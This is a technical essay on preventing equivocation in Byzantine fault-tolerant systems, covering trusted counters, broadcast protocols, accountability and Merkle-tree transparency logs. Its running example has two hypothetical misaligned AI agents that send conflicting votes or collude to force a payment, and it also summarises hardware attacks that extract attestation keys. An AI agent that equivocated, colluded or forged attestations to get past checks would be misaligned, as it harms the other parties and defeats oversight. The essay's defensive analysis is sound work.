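# Transparency logs, gossip and blockchains as software substitutes for trusted hardware against equivocation

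## Equivocation and the trusted chips that prevent it

In distributed computing, equivocation means sending conflicting statements to different recipients when the protocol requires everyone to receive the same one. Someone who spends a digital coin twice equivocates by telling each payee that the coin is unspent. A file server equivocates when it shows one user a document with yesterday's edits and another user the same document without them. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the early 1980s, because a single equivocating member can split a group that has to reach a joint decision. One remedy, dating from 2007, is a small trusted chip in every participant's machine. Software alternatives include public append-only logs, readers who compare what a log showed them, independent parties who countersign the log's state, and blockchains. How well these can replace the chips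 depends on what the chips guarantee, how much delay the software alternatives add and whom their users have to trust.

A Byzantine fault is arbitrary misbehaviour by a participant, such as lying, equivocating or staying silent. Researchers write n for the number of participants and f for the largest number that may be Byzantine. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a tag on a message that only the holder of a private key can produce and anybody with the matching public key can check.

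### Five agents and one payment

Suppose five AI agents, A to E, each run by a different company, vote on releasing a payment from a shared account. Each agent sends its vote to the other four, counts all five votes and follows the majority. A, B and C are honest. D and E are misaligned, so n = 5 and f = 2. A votes for the payment, B and C vote against it, and D sends everyone a vote for it. The vote is now tied at two to two. E then sends "approve" to A and B, and "reject" to C.

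| Counted by | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | D's vote | E's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | reject | reject | approve | approve | 3 to 2, release |
| B | approve | reject | reject | approve | approve | 3 to 2, release |
| C | approve | reject | reject | approve | reject | 2 to 3, refuse |

All three honest agents applied the rule correctly, yet they disagree. A's and B's records show that the money has left the account, while C's show that it is still there, so their later decisions about the balance will start from different facts. Signatures alone do not help, because E genuinely signs both votes and neither A nor C can see anything wrong in what it has received.

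*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gave this behaviour its name and works through a similar case with four servers, two of them faulty. The servers run PBFT, a standard protocol for keeping copies of a service consistent, and a server may execute a request once three of the four agree on its place in the order. While the two honest servers cannot reach each other, the faulty servers tell one that request a comes first and the other that request b does. Each honest server counts three in agreement, including itself, and executes the request. PBFT is designed to tolerate only one faulty server in four, so this is not a bug in the protocol. But to do this damage, the faulty servers must be able to give two different accounts of the same step.

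Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, put the missing guarantee into a formula. A sender p attaches a natural number k, the statement number, to each message m. The predicate valid_p(k, m) is true exactly when k validates m and the pair came from p. Non-equivocation then requires that

valid_p(k, m) ∧ valid_p(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′

If the payment vote is statement number 7 and E's "approve" validates under 7, no "reject" from E can validate under 7 as well.

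Under this condition, E can still vote dishonestly if it casts the same vote everywhere, and it can withhold its vote from some of the others. Madsen's 2023 thesis, *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution*, which includes a chapter written with Søren Debois, distinguishes two guarantees. Under strong non-equivocation, a statement reaches all recipients or none. Under weak non-equivocation, only one statement is possible, but the sender chooses who receives it. Chips give at best the weak kind, since no chip can force its owner to send a message. E could therefore send "approve" to A and B and nothing to C, who would be left waiting at two against two. This does less harm than sending conflicting votes, because C has not committed to the opposite result and A can forward E's vote to it.

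### A trusted log and a trusted counter

Attested append-only memory, or A2M, is the design that Chun and colleagues proposed. Each machine contains a small trusted module that holds numbered logs. The append operation moves the log's counter up by one, writes the new value x into the slot with that number, H, and computes a running fingerprint of the whole history,

d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_{H−1})

where h is the hash function and ‖ joins strings end to end. The module has no operation for replacing a value. Its owner can skip slots or delete old ones, but the module then reports those slots as skipped or forgotten, and nobody can fill them again. A lookup operation returns the content of a slot under the module's own signature. A further operation returns the last entry together with a random number that the questioner supplied, so that the owner cannot pass off an old answer as the current end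 of the log.

For the vote, the agents would agree that a ballot counts only if it arrives with such a signed lookup for slot 7. E has to write its vote into slot 7 before it can send a valid ballot to anyone, and after that it can send only that vote. Each agent must announce beforehand which module it has and which log it uses for voting, because otherwise E could use a second log to send C a different vote.

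Two years later, *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the module to a counter and a key, in a device called a trinket that can be attached over USB. Suppose E's counter is at 6. E sends the trinket the hash of its vote and asks for the value 7. The trinket checks that 7 is not lower than the current value, signs a record containing its own identity, the counter's identity, the old value 6, the new value 7 and the hash, and sets the counter to 7. If E asks for 7 again with a different vote, the new record will show 7 as both the old and new values. Recipients treat such a record as a report of the counter's current value and do not accept it as a vote. The trinket also gives every counter it creates a number that it never reuses, so E cannot delete a counter and restart it under the same identity.

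Levin and colleagues argue that a module that must sign a million statements needs about 20 bits of storage, enough to count them. With fewer, it would have to return to an earlier internal state, which would hold no record of what it had signed since. The logs themselves can be kept in untrusted storage, such as an ordinary disk. Levin and colleagues rebuilt A2M this way, using two trinket counters per log.

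The chip ties one message to one number, but it does not determine which number belongs to which decision, so the protocol's designer has to settle that. If the agents have not agreed that the payment vote is number 7, E can attest "approve" as number 7 and "reject" as number 8, then show the first to A and B and the second to C, without breaking the formal condition. Levin and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied trinkets to the file-sharing system BitTorrent, where a peer could hide a piece of a file it had received without using any number twice. They fixed it by changing what the peer has to attest to.

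### Measured costs

Chun and colleagues tested A2M by compiling a software package on a replicated file system, using 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 machines. Plain PBFT on four servers took 28.4 seconds. The version in which A2M guards every step needed only three servers to survive one fault. It took 29.5 seconds, 4.1% longer than PBFT, when the module authenticated its records with shared secret keys, and 61.9 seconds, 118.4% longer, with digital signatures. The test conditions favored the design somewhat, because the prototype left out the procedure for replacing a failed leader and the "trusted module" was a software library with an artificial delay of one microsecond per call. When the researchers raised that delay to a millisecond, about as long as a call to another machine on the same local network takes, the shared-key version took 192.5 seconds, or 101.6 when it bundled its calls. A public log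 is always reached over a network, so the results with the one-millisecond delay are the fairer comparison for software substitutes.

Levin and colleagues used a commercial smartcard in a USB reader. Attesting a message took 129 milliseconds with a shared secret key and 230 with a signature. Checking a shared-key attestation took another 86 milliseconds because that check also has to run on the card. They say the hardware was slow because manufacturers design trusted hardware to perform a few operations while a computer starts up, not several per message.

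This is fast enough for the five agents, since a payment decision can easily wait half a second. With shared keys, an agent needs 129 milliseconds for its own vote and 86 for each of the four others it checks, a little under half a second plus network time. With signatures, it needs 230 milliseconds for its own vote and can check the others on its ordinary processor. No agent has to ask another what E said. Those cards would have been too slow for a service handling thousands of requests a second.

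### Reasons to do without the chips

The most obvious objection to trusted chips is that every participant needs one. An agent without a chip can still equivocate, and a group that admits agents from many companies cannot assume that they all run on suitable machines. Small chips are common, though. *Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption* (Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues) names two existing products that can serve as the trusted hardware, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip, and the YubiKey, a login key that plugs into a USB port.

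Whether the trusted part has to be a chip depends on who is misbehaving. Chun and colleagues distinguish a machine whose owner means well but whose software has gone wrong from a machine whose owner is misbehaving. A misaligned agent with an honest operator is the first kind, and that operator could keep the append-only log in an ordinary program outside the agent's reach, such as the software that runs virtual machines. But the other four companies would then have to rely on that operator's honesty and competence. If they won't, only two of the five placements that Chun and colleagues consider remain, which are tamper-resistant hardware and a separate service run by a provider everyone trusts. They thought the service would be too slow for most purposes, but tolerable for slow-moving ones such as certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys. Public transparency logs were later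 adopted for certificates, and they require less trust in the provider.

Trusted hardware moves the trust to its manufacturer. A trinket can be trusted only if its certificate leads back to an authority that oversaw production and kept the secrets safe. Server processors work the same way. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a scheme in which a root key held by AMD certifies a key for each processor family, and that key certifies one for each chip. A manufacturer that leaked or misused its keys could produce chips that equivocate but whose attestations pass every check.

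Attackers have also extracted keys from finished products. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor meant to run a program safely even if the machine's owner is hostile. Using second-hand parts, they built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's memory and its processor. Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so the team could tell which entries of a precomputed table the processor fetched during a single signing operation and work out the private key behind Intel's attestations. The machines they took keys from were fully up to date. With such a key, E's operator could run an altered counter program that signs number 7 twice and forge a report that the genuine program is running in a protected area. A and C would each verify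 their version of the vote and, trusting the hardware, would have no reason to compare the two.

The manufacturers do not regard this as their problem. AMD wrote in its notice on the attack, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. That position makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre, but it is little help to five companies that wanted the chip because they do not trust each other's machine rooms.

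It is less clear how much of this applies to a smartcard or a TPM. The Intel key was exposed because it passed through main memory, so this method would have nothing to record if a device kept its key on the chip. Yandamuri and colleagues also expect smaller devices to have fewer flaws. A secret kept on the chip can still be exposed, though. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret seed built into AMD's EPYC Milan server chips, so an attacker with full control of the host need not open the case.

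### Prevention and detection

A working chip prevents equivocation because the second vote never validates, so no honest agent acts on it. Other systems let the conflicting votes through and expose them later. Levin and colleagues' example is PeerReview, a 2007 system in which each participant keeps a signed log of its messages and a set of witnesses audits that log. Anyone who receives a message forwards the sender's signed record of it to the sender's witnesses. In the payment case, A and C would each report the vote they received from E, and the witnesses would hold two signed votes under number 7. Any outsider could check this proof against E, and no one could fabricate such proof against an honest agent. However, the witnesses would get it only after A and B had released the money.

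Detection may be enough where the group can undo the damage or where, as the PeerReview paper argues, fear of exposure keeps participants honest. That fear seems a weaker deterrent for a misaligned agent that expects to gain more from one payment than it can lose afterwards. Detection also requires clients to compare notes. As Chun and colleagues point out, two clients that a server has shown different histories cannot otherwise discover the difference. In PeerReview, the extra traffic from these comparisons grows with the square of the number of witnesses, whereas with trinkets attached it grows only linearly.

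Software can also prevent equivocation, if the recipients are willing to wait. Nysiad, a 2008 system that Levin and colleagues also discuss, assigns each machine a set of guards, which agree on what the machine sent before anyone acts on it. The five agents could similarly hold the payment until A, B and C have shown each other the votes they received from E. They would need no chip, but they would have to be able to reach one another, and every decision would take at least one more exchange of messages.

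## When non-equivocation lowers the number of agents needed

A guarantee against equivocation removes one way for a dishonest agent to cheat. A2M and the trinket were also meant to let a group survive f Byzantine members with 2f + 1 participants instead of 3f + 1. With two misaligned agents, the group would need five members instead of seven. Whether a group can be this small depends on what it knows about network delays, and on whether one agent can prove to another what a third has told it.

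### Where 3f + 1 comes from

In an asynchronous network, messages between honest agents eventually arrive, but with no known limit on the delay. An agent that has heard nothing from D cannot tell whether D is silent or its message is slow. Up to f agents may never answer, so each agent must be ready to act once it has heard from n − f agents, counting itself.

Suppose A acts on one set of n − f answers and C acts on another. The two sets have at least n − 2f members in common. If they are all Byzantine, each could have given A one answer and C the opposite. To rule this out, the overlap must contain more than f agents, so n − 2f > f, which gives n > 3f. With seven agents and f = 2, any two sets of five share at least three agents, and at least one of them is honest. With five agents, two sets of three may share only E.

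If E cannot equivocate, though, sharing only E is enough, because E cannot back both results. The overlap then needs only one member of any kind, so n − 2f ≥ 1 and n = 2f + 1 is enough. This is roughly why trusted logs and counters seemed to reduce the number of participants needed by f. The argument depends on agents being able to trust what they hear about E from each other.

### Neither guarantee is enough alone

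In 2012, Clement and colleagues showed that this assumption matters for reliable broadcast, in which one sender has a message for the whole group. An honest sender's message must get through, and if any honest member delivers a message (accepts it as final), all honest members must deliver the same one. When members can only crash, f + 1 participants are enough. With Byzantine members in an asynchronous network, the group needs 3f + 1, and they proved that neither non-equivocation alone nor signatures alone reduces that number. The same is true of harder problems such as consensus, where the group must agree on one value.

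We first consider signatures without non-equivocation. Given a protocol claimed to work with only 3f agents, we split the agents into groups X, Y and Z of f agents each, with the sender in X, and compare three runs.

| Run | Behaviour of X | Other events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest; the sender broadcasts m | Y crashes at the start | X and Z deliver m |
| 2 | Honest; the sender broadcasts m′ | Z crashes at the start | X and Y deliver m′ |
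| 3 | Byzantine; treats Z as in run 1 and Y as in run 2 | The network holds up all messages between Y and Z | Z delivers m, Y delivers m′ |

In runs 1 and 2, the surviving groups must deliver without the crashed one, since the protocol is supposed to tolerate f failures. In run 3, Z receives the same messages as in run 1, so it delivers as it did then, and Y likewise repeats run 2. Both have delivered before they can compare what they received. Signatures don't prevent this because the members of X sign both versions with their own keys.

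In the proof for non-equivocation without signatures, the sender is an honest member of X and broadcasts m. The Byzantine members of Y behave towards Z as though the sender had broadcast m′, while the network delays all messages between X and Z. Z cannot distinguish this from a run in which the sender did broadcast m′ and its direct messages are slow. Z would have to deliver m′ in that run, so it delivers m′ here too, while X delivers m. The members of Y have lied without contradicting themselves, so a counter on each of their machines would not have detected the lie.

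A signature from the sender would have stopped Y, as long as Z could check it second-hand. Researchers call this transferable authentication. *uBFT*, a 2022 design for very fast replication, draws the standard contrast between digital signatures, which it counts as transferable, and arrays of message authentication codes, which it does not. Such a code is a tag computed with a key that sender and recipient share. C can check the tag on a message from E, but C could also have made that tag itself, so the tag doesn't prove to A that E sent the message.

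### Preventing equivocation with the group's own members

Software can stop a member from equivocating even when delays have no limit. Gabriel Bracha's broadcast protocol from the 1980s, which Clement and colleagues reproduce, works by having everyone repeat what they heard:

1. The sender sends its message to all members.
2. Each member echoes the first version it receives to everyone else.
3. A member that collects (n + f + 1)/2 matching echoes, rounded up, announces that it is ready to accept that version. It also does so on seeing f + 1 such announcements from others.
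4. A member delivers the version once n − f members have announced it.

With seven agents and f = 2, step 3 requires five echoes. Any two sets of five echoes share at least three agents, and at least one of those is honest. Because an honest agent echoes only once, two versions can't both get five echoes. With five agents, the same formula requires four echoes, so D and E can block every message by staying silent, since only three honest agents remain. Lowering the requirement to three would let E equivocate again. If E sends "approve" to A and B and "reject" to C, and D and E echo both versions, each version gets at least three echoes.

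So a group that guards against equivocation only by having its members echo messages to each other still needs 3f + 1 members. *uBFT* states this as a general limit and concludes that a group of 2f + 1 needs some component that can fail only by crashing. A trusted chip is one such component. A software substitute must either rely on parties outside the group, whose honesty does not depend on D and E, or rely on a known limit on message delays.

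### Turning crash-tolerant protocols into Byzantine-tolerant ones

With both guarantees, the number of agents needed does fall. Clement and colleagues proved this with a general translation. It takes a protocol designed for members that can only crash and wraps its sending and receiving steps so that the protocol tolerates the same number of Byzantine members. A consensus protocol that tolerates f crashes among 2f + 1 members becomes one that tolerates f Byzantine members among 2f + 1.

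The wrapper makes every sender show its work. Along with message m and statement number k, the sender transmits the list of all messages it has received and the list of all it has sent, and it signs the whole bundle. The recipient then goes through these checks before it lets the protocol see m:

1. It verifies the signature and checks that k matches the length of the two lists.
2. It verifies the signature on every message in the lists.
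3. It starts a fresh copy of the sender's program, feeds it the received messages in order, and checks that the program's output matches what the sender claims to have sent.
4. It applies the same checks to each received message, to make sure that those senders also followed their programs.

Suppose E's ballot must depend on balance reports from A, B and C. E cannot invent a report from B, because it would need B's signature. It cannot draw a conclusion the reports do not support, because C would replay the calculation and get a different answer. It could still try to keep two histories, each internally valid, and show one to A and the other to C. Earlier translations required only that messages from one sender arrive in order, and Clement and colleagues point out that this does not help when each recipient sees only one of the histories. The statement numbers prevent this, because E can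 make only one statement numbered 7. To the others, E now appears either to behave correctly or to be silent, and the original protocol already tolerates silence.

The translation adds no participants or messages, but it makes the messages very long. Clement and colleagues call replaying nearly the whole system for each message "clearly not a practical strategy" and suggest reusing earlier checks and agreeing on saved states from time to time. More recent systems rely on the same two underlying guarantees but use faster hardware. *Recipe* (2025) applies these guarantees to existing crash-tolerant replication protocols in the cloud and has recipients reject valid but stale messages that an attacker resends.

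Step 3 requires the recipient to have the sender's program, and the program's state and inputs must determine its next message. This is a hard condition for an agent built on a language model, and protocols that flip coins do not meet it either. If E reports its coin flips as an input, it can pick convenient ones and the replay will still succeed. This gap matters because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one member may crash. Designers get around that result by using randomness, by assuming that message delays eventually become bounded, or by giving up guaranteed termination. To make the translation work for coin-flipping protocols, a designer would have to make the flips checkable, for instance by deriving them from a key the sender committed to beforehand. *TNIC* (2025), which describes a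 trusted network card built on the same two guarantees, cites the 2012 result as showing that the translation is "always" possible, which seems too broad.

The replay also cannot check inputs from outside the protocol, which Clement and colleagues assume are valid. An agent's own preference is one such input, so the replay cannot detect a dishonest vote.

*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) distinguishes weak agreement from strong agreement, in which only the inputs of honest members count as valid. Non-equivocation with signatures gives weak agreement against any dishonest minority. Strong agreement still requires n > 3f unless message delays have a known limit. This bound holds even when faulty members can only crash, so translating a crash-tolerant protocol cannot give strong agreement with fewer members.

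To see why, suppose that in the payment vote A, B and C vote "reject", while D and E vote "approve" to everyone, without equivocating. A cannot count on receiving more than three votes. If D's and E's votes arrive first, A sees two approvals and one rejection. A good five-member protocol can ensure that A, B and C reach the same result, but it may be the result D and E wanted. The agents can protect themselves by releasing money only on three signed approvals, since at least one must come from an honest agent. But they then cannot tell a refusal from a delayed vote, so a payment may hang indefinitely.

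Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) question whether groups of 2f + 1 are worth having. In such a group, only f + 1 members are sure to take part in a given step, and f of those may be malicious, so only one honest member is guaranteed to execute the operation. An outside client usually waits for f + 1 matching replies to be certain that one is honest, and it may not get them. In the payment case, the bank would want three matching instructions but might receive one honest instruction and two false ones. Gupta and colleagues also note that many designs assume a trusted component never loses its data, which the hardware does not ensure. A reply, *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), finds flaws in these arguments and maintains that reducing the group size needed for Byzantine tolerance to 2f + 1 is the most worthwhile use of trusted components. For a small group of companies, the objection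 about clients seems more practical, because the bank is such a client and somebody would have to design its side of the protocol for the smaller group.

### Weak and strong non-equivocation

The 2012 proofs use the weak guarantee, which lets E choose who hears its statement. Madsen and Debois found that this had caused some confusion. Another group had conjectured that non-equivocation alone would be enough in asynchronous networks, which seemed to contradict Clement and colleagues. The two groups were using different definitions, and the conjecture concerned a guarantee closer to the strong one.

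Madsen and Debois then matched each kind to a classic agreement problem, in networks where every message between honest members arrives within a known time. Weak non-equivocation solves crusader agreement, a problem Danny Dolev posed in the early 1980s, where each honest member either gets the sender's value or learns that the sender is faulty, and all who get a value get the same one. Suppose E's chip forces a single vote and E sends "approve" only to A and B. A and B then hold "approve", while C receives nothing by the deadline and so knows that E is faulty. Conversely, a group can use any method for crusader agreement to obtain weak non-equivocation.

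C still doesn't know what A and B have. If E were the only dishonest agent, C could ask the other agents and believe their answers. But D is also dishonest and can tell C that E voted "reject", which C cannot check unless votes are signed. Madsen and Debois give an algorithm that resolves such cases whenever n > 2f. It takes f + 1 rounds of messages, which is the minimum, and the number of messages grows as n to the power f + 1. That is roughly a hundred messages for five agents, but too many to manage for large groups. Madsen and Debois leave a more efficient version to future work.

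Strong non-equivocation prevents E from choosing which agents receive its message. It usually comes from the communication channel, whereas a chip would sit with the sender. If the five agents share a broadcast channel, on which everyone hears the same thing at the same time, E can only speak to all of them or to none. This solves Byzantine broadcast in one round, because every honest agent takes the value it heard, and if E stays silent, they all hear nothing. It works with any number of dishonest agents.

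Neither kind of non-equivocation forces anyone to send a message. Madsen describes two companies that follow a shared business process and compete for a valuable last step. When one takes the opening step, the other becomes entitled to act, but only if it hears about that step. If the first company tells no one, it can carry on alone and claim the last step itself without equivocating in either sense.

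### When delays have a known limit

Blum defines a network as synchronous if every message from an honest party arrives within a fixed time limit that all parties know. An agent that has heard nothing from D by the deadline can therefore conclude that D is faulty rather than slow. Madsen and Debois collected the thresholds for this setting. In broadcast, the group has to agree on one sender's value. In consensus, every member proposes a value, and if all honest members propose the same one, the group must choose it.

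| What members have | Broadcast | Consensus | Smallest group for f = 2 (broadcast / consensus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signatures nor non-equivocation | n > 3f | n > 3f | 7 / 7 |
| Weak non-equivocation | n > 2f | n > 2f | 5 / 5 |
| Signatures | n > f | n > 2f | 3 / 5 |
| Strong non-equivocation | n > f | n > 2f | 3 / 5 |

Signatures work at least as well here as a chip that gives weak non-equivocation, and they work better for broadcast. Five agents that sign their votes and can rely on a deadline already tolerate two dishonest members, and adding chips would not reduce the number of agents needed.

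Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong published the protocol behind the signature row in 1983. It runs for f + 1 rounds, which is three in the payment case. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone. In every later round, a member that has just accepted a new value adds its signature and forwards the value to the rest. A member accepts a value in round r only if the value carries r different signatures, including the sender's. At the end, a member that has accepted exactly one value adopts it. Otherwise, it adopts an agreed default, such as treating the vote as void.

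When E sends "approve" to A and B and "reject" to C, the three honest agents forward what they got in round 2. All three now hold both versions under E's signature and void E's vote. That leaves two approvals against two rejections, so nobody releases the money.

The third round protects against accomplices. Suppose E sends "approve" to A, B and C, and sends a signed "reject" only to D, its accomplice. If D adds its signature and shows the message to A in round 2, A can sign it and pass it to B and C in round 3. They accept it because it has three signatures, and all three members void the vote. If D waits until round 3 to show it to A, the message needs three signatures but has only E's and D's, so A ignores it. In general, a value that first appears in the last round needs f + 1 signatures to be accepted. At least one of these is from an honest member, who has already sent the value to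 everybody. Dolev and Strong also showed that every deterministic protocol needs at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case.

To settle the payment, the agents run five of these broadcasts in parallel, one for each vote, and apply the same counting rule to the results. The decision takes three times the assumed maximum delay, so if the agents allow ten seconds for a message, they decide after thirty. A shorter limit gives faster decisions but risks splitting the group. If A's forwarded copy of "reject" reaches B and C after the deadline, A voids E's vote while B and C count it, even though every honest agent followed the protocol.

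A broadcast channel removes the need for most of these rounds and also helps with harder problems. Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or proved in 1989 that a group with an honest majority (n = 2f + 1) can jointly compute any function of its members' private inputs if it has a global broadcast channel and a private line between each pair of members. Their result allows a tiny probability of error and does not rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Fitzi and Maurer showed, according to Madsen and Debois, that broadcast channels joining only three members at a time are enough to build broadcast for the entire group when n > 2f.

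Under local broadcast, every message a member sends reaches all its neighbours identically. Muhammad Samir Khan, Syed Shalan Naqvi and Nitin Vaidya (2019) showed that consensus without signatures is then possible exactly when every member has at least 2f neighbours and the network stays connected after losing any ⌊3f/2⌋ members. Ordinary point-to-point links require n ≥ 3f + 1 and a network that stays connected after losing any 2f members. For f = 2, local broadcast requires each member to have at least four neighbours and the network to stay connected after losing any three members. Five fully connected members just meet these conditions. If two of them can no longer hear each other, each has only three neighbours and consensus is no longer guaranteed.

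### Evidence before the decision and evidence after it

A public log, a set of outside signers or a blockchain can replace the chips in an asynchronous group of 2f + 1 agents only if each agent, before acting on a statement it received, gets evidence that no conflicting statement can be valid. The agent must also be able to pass that evidence on, so that others can check it without trusting the agent.

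The evidence must also be reliable when Byzantine members collude. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) addresses this problem in a system where machines can read parts of each other's memory directly. One Byzantine member can sign two messages under the same number, and a second can claim to have properly delivered whichever version suits them. The design therefore validates a message against a proof that anyone can check, rather than trusting a member's claim that it delivered the message. An outside service that confirms statements has the same problem if D can vouch for E.

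If evidence comes only after the decision, the group instead gets what researchers call accountability. In *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues studied how much accountability is possible when delays have no known limit. They define a proof of culpability as a set of messages from one sender that no correct participant would send together. Two signed votes from E under number 7 are an example.

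Silence can never prove misbehavior in this setting, because an honest agent with a slow connection looks the same. For this reason, PeerReview, the auditing system from 2007, can sometimes only keep a member under permanent suspicion. Civit and colleagues prove that any irrevocable accusation must rest on something the accused wrongly sent. They distinguish equivocation from what they call evasion, which means sending a message without having received the messages that would justify it. Equivocation is easier to expose, because the two conflicting statements are enough to prove it. To expose evasion, an observer needs to know what the sender had received, and a missing message may still be in transit.

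Their solution resembles the 2012 translation. Members broadcast every message together with the history that led to it, and recipients ignore a message until they have verified that history. Evasion then has no effect on honest members, and only equivocation can make them disagree. The broadcasts multiply the traffic by a factor that can grow with n².

In return, if a protocol tolerates t₀ Byzantine members and honest members still reach conflicting results, every honest member eventually holds proof against at least t₀ + 1 culprits. An asynchronous protocol for five agents without chips can tolerate one dishonest member, so if D and E split the other three, A, B and C will all eventually be able to prove the guilt of both. But this proof does not raise the number of dishonest members the group can tolerate. Civit and colleagues still require that number to be below n/3, as in any such protocol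 without a trusted component, so five agents with two dishonest members are still one over the limit when the payment goes out.

Some blockchains add a financial penalty to the threat of exposure. Participants lodge a deposit, and the system confiscates it if they equivocate, which is known as slashing. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* shows that slashing cannot work against an attacker who controls a third or more of the resources if delays have no known bound. If delays are bounded, it can work against an attacker with less than two thirds, which is one reason for making participants wait a long time before they can withdraw their deposits. Two misaligned agents out of five, with equal deposits, hold 40 percent, so slashing can protect the group from them only if, again, delays are bounded.

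*Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR* (Gong, Camilo and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to reconcile the records after more members of a replicated system have failed than its design allowed for. Such a recovery procedure could return A, B and C to a single account history, but someone would still have to persuade the bank to reverse the transfer.

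## Append-only logs and the proofs they give

A transparency log is a public append-only list whose operator can prove that it contains a given entry and that nobody has altered earlier entries. Anyone can check these proofs and pass them on, so an agent could demand one before it acts on another agent's vote. The best-known logs belong to Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Other services have since built logs of software packages and encryption keys.

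### Merkle trees

The proofs come from a Merkle tree, which condenses a whole list into a single hash. The definition used here is from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). For a log with eight entries, d0 to d7, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, the root. As before, h is the hash function and ‖ joins strings. The two digits after N give the first and last entries that the hash covers.

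| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | L0 = h(0 ‖ d0), L1 = h(0 ‖ d1), … , L7 = h(0 ‖ d7) |
| Pairs | N01 = h(1 ‖ L0 ‖ L1), N23 = h(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3), N45 = h(1 ‖ L4 ‖ L5), N67 = h(1 ‖ L6 ‖ L7) |
| Fours | N03 = h(1 ‖ N01 ‖ N23), N47 = h(1 ‖ N45 ‖ N67) |
| Root | R8 = h(1 ‖ N03 ‖ N47) |

The leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that distinguishes entries from pairs of hashes. Without it, an attacker could pass off the two hashes inside N01 as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below that number, so seven entries split into four and three.

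An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. Suppose C knows R8 and wants to check d5. The operator sends [L4, N67, N03], and C computes

L5 = h(0 ‖ d5)
N45 = h(1 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
N47 = h(1 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
R8 = h(1 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

If the last line gives the R8 that C already has, d5 is in the log at position 5. To fake this, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

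A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log only adds entries to an earlier one. When the log had four entries, its root was R4 = N03. The proof from size four to size eight is one hash, [N47]. C computes h(1 ‖ R4 ‖ N47), and if the result is R8, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. The proof from size six to size eight is longer, [N45, N67, N03], because the old root R6 = h(1 ‖ N03 ‖ N45) does not occur in the larger tree. C rebuilds R6 from N03 and N45, and R8 from all three hashes.

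Both kinds of proof stay short because each hash represents a whole branch of the tree. In a log of a billion entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with 32-byte hashes. A consistency proof needs at most 31, based on the limit Laurie and colleagues give for a log of n entries, which is log₂ n rounded up, plus one. Doubling the log raises each maximum by one hash.

### Checkpoints and fat signatures

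C can check a proof only against a root that it has some reason to accept, so the operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash at that size. Certificate Transparency calls this a signed tree head and adds a timestamp.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, shows how the pieces fit together. His server lets people look up the public key for an email address, for use with the encryption program age. Without a log, a dishonest or hacked server could give one victim a false key and hardly anybody would notice. In its simplest form, the version with a log works as follows:

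1. A user clicks a link sent to their email address and submits a public key.
2. The server appends the pair (address, key) to its log, waits for a checkpoint that covers the new entry, and stores the entry's position.
3. When somebody looks up the address, the server returns the key, the position, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint.
4. The client program hashes the address it asked for together with the key it received, computes the root from the proof, and compares it with the checkpoint. It also checks the operator's signature against a public key that comes with the program.

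Step 4 needs no further contact with the log. Valsorda calls the bundle a "fat signature" because a program can check it wherever it could check an ordinary digital signature, and a recipient can forward it to others. The log took fewer than 500 lines of code, including the privacy measures and outside signatures he adds later. The server issues checkpoints at most once a second, so an entry that arrives just after another may wait about a second. This is slower than the smartcard that Levin and colleagues tested, but fast enough for a payment vote.

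The proof shows that the operator has committed itself to the entry in a log that the owner of the address can search, but not that the key is the right one. Valsorda's client has an option that does this search by downloading the entire log and listing every key ever entered for an address. In his first version, the operator could still hide a recent entry by serving the owner an old checkpoint. He recommends checking the checkpoint's age using the times that outside signers add to it.

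### Two votes under one number

Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* asks of any log what the entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. For the five agents, an entry could be the agent's name, the statement number and a hash of the statement. E's vote on the payment would then be (E, 7, h("approve")). Agents should be able to add entries only in their own names, because otherwise D could use up B's number 7 with an invented entry before B votes. The operator would therefore require the agent's signature on each entry and store the signature in the log, where others can check it.

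Before acting on a vote from E, C would

1. check E's signature on the vote,
2. build the entry from E's name, the number 7 and the hash of the vote,
3. compute the root from that entry and the inclusion proof, and
4. compare the root with a checkpoint signed by the operator.

These checks do not stop E from equivocating. An append-only log prevents deletions and changes, but it can hold two entries with the same agent and number. Suppose E logs (E, 7, h("approve")) as d2 and (E, 7, h("reject")) as d5. It sends A and B its approval with the proof [L3, N01, N47], and sends C its rejection with the proof [L4, N67, N03]. Both proofs lead to R8. All three honest agents have checked their version against the same checkpoint from an honest operator, but they still reach different results.

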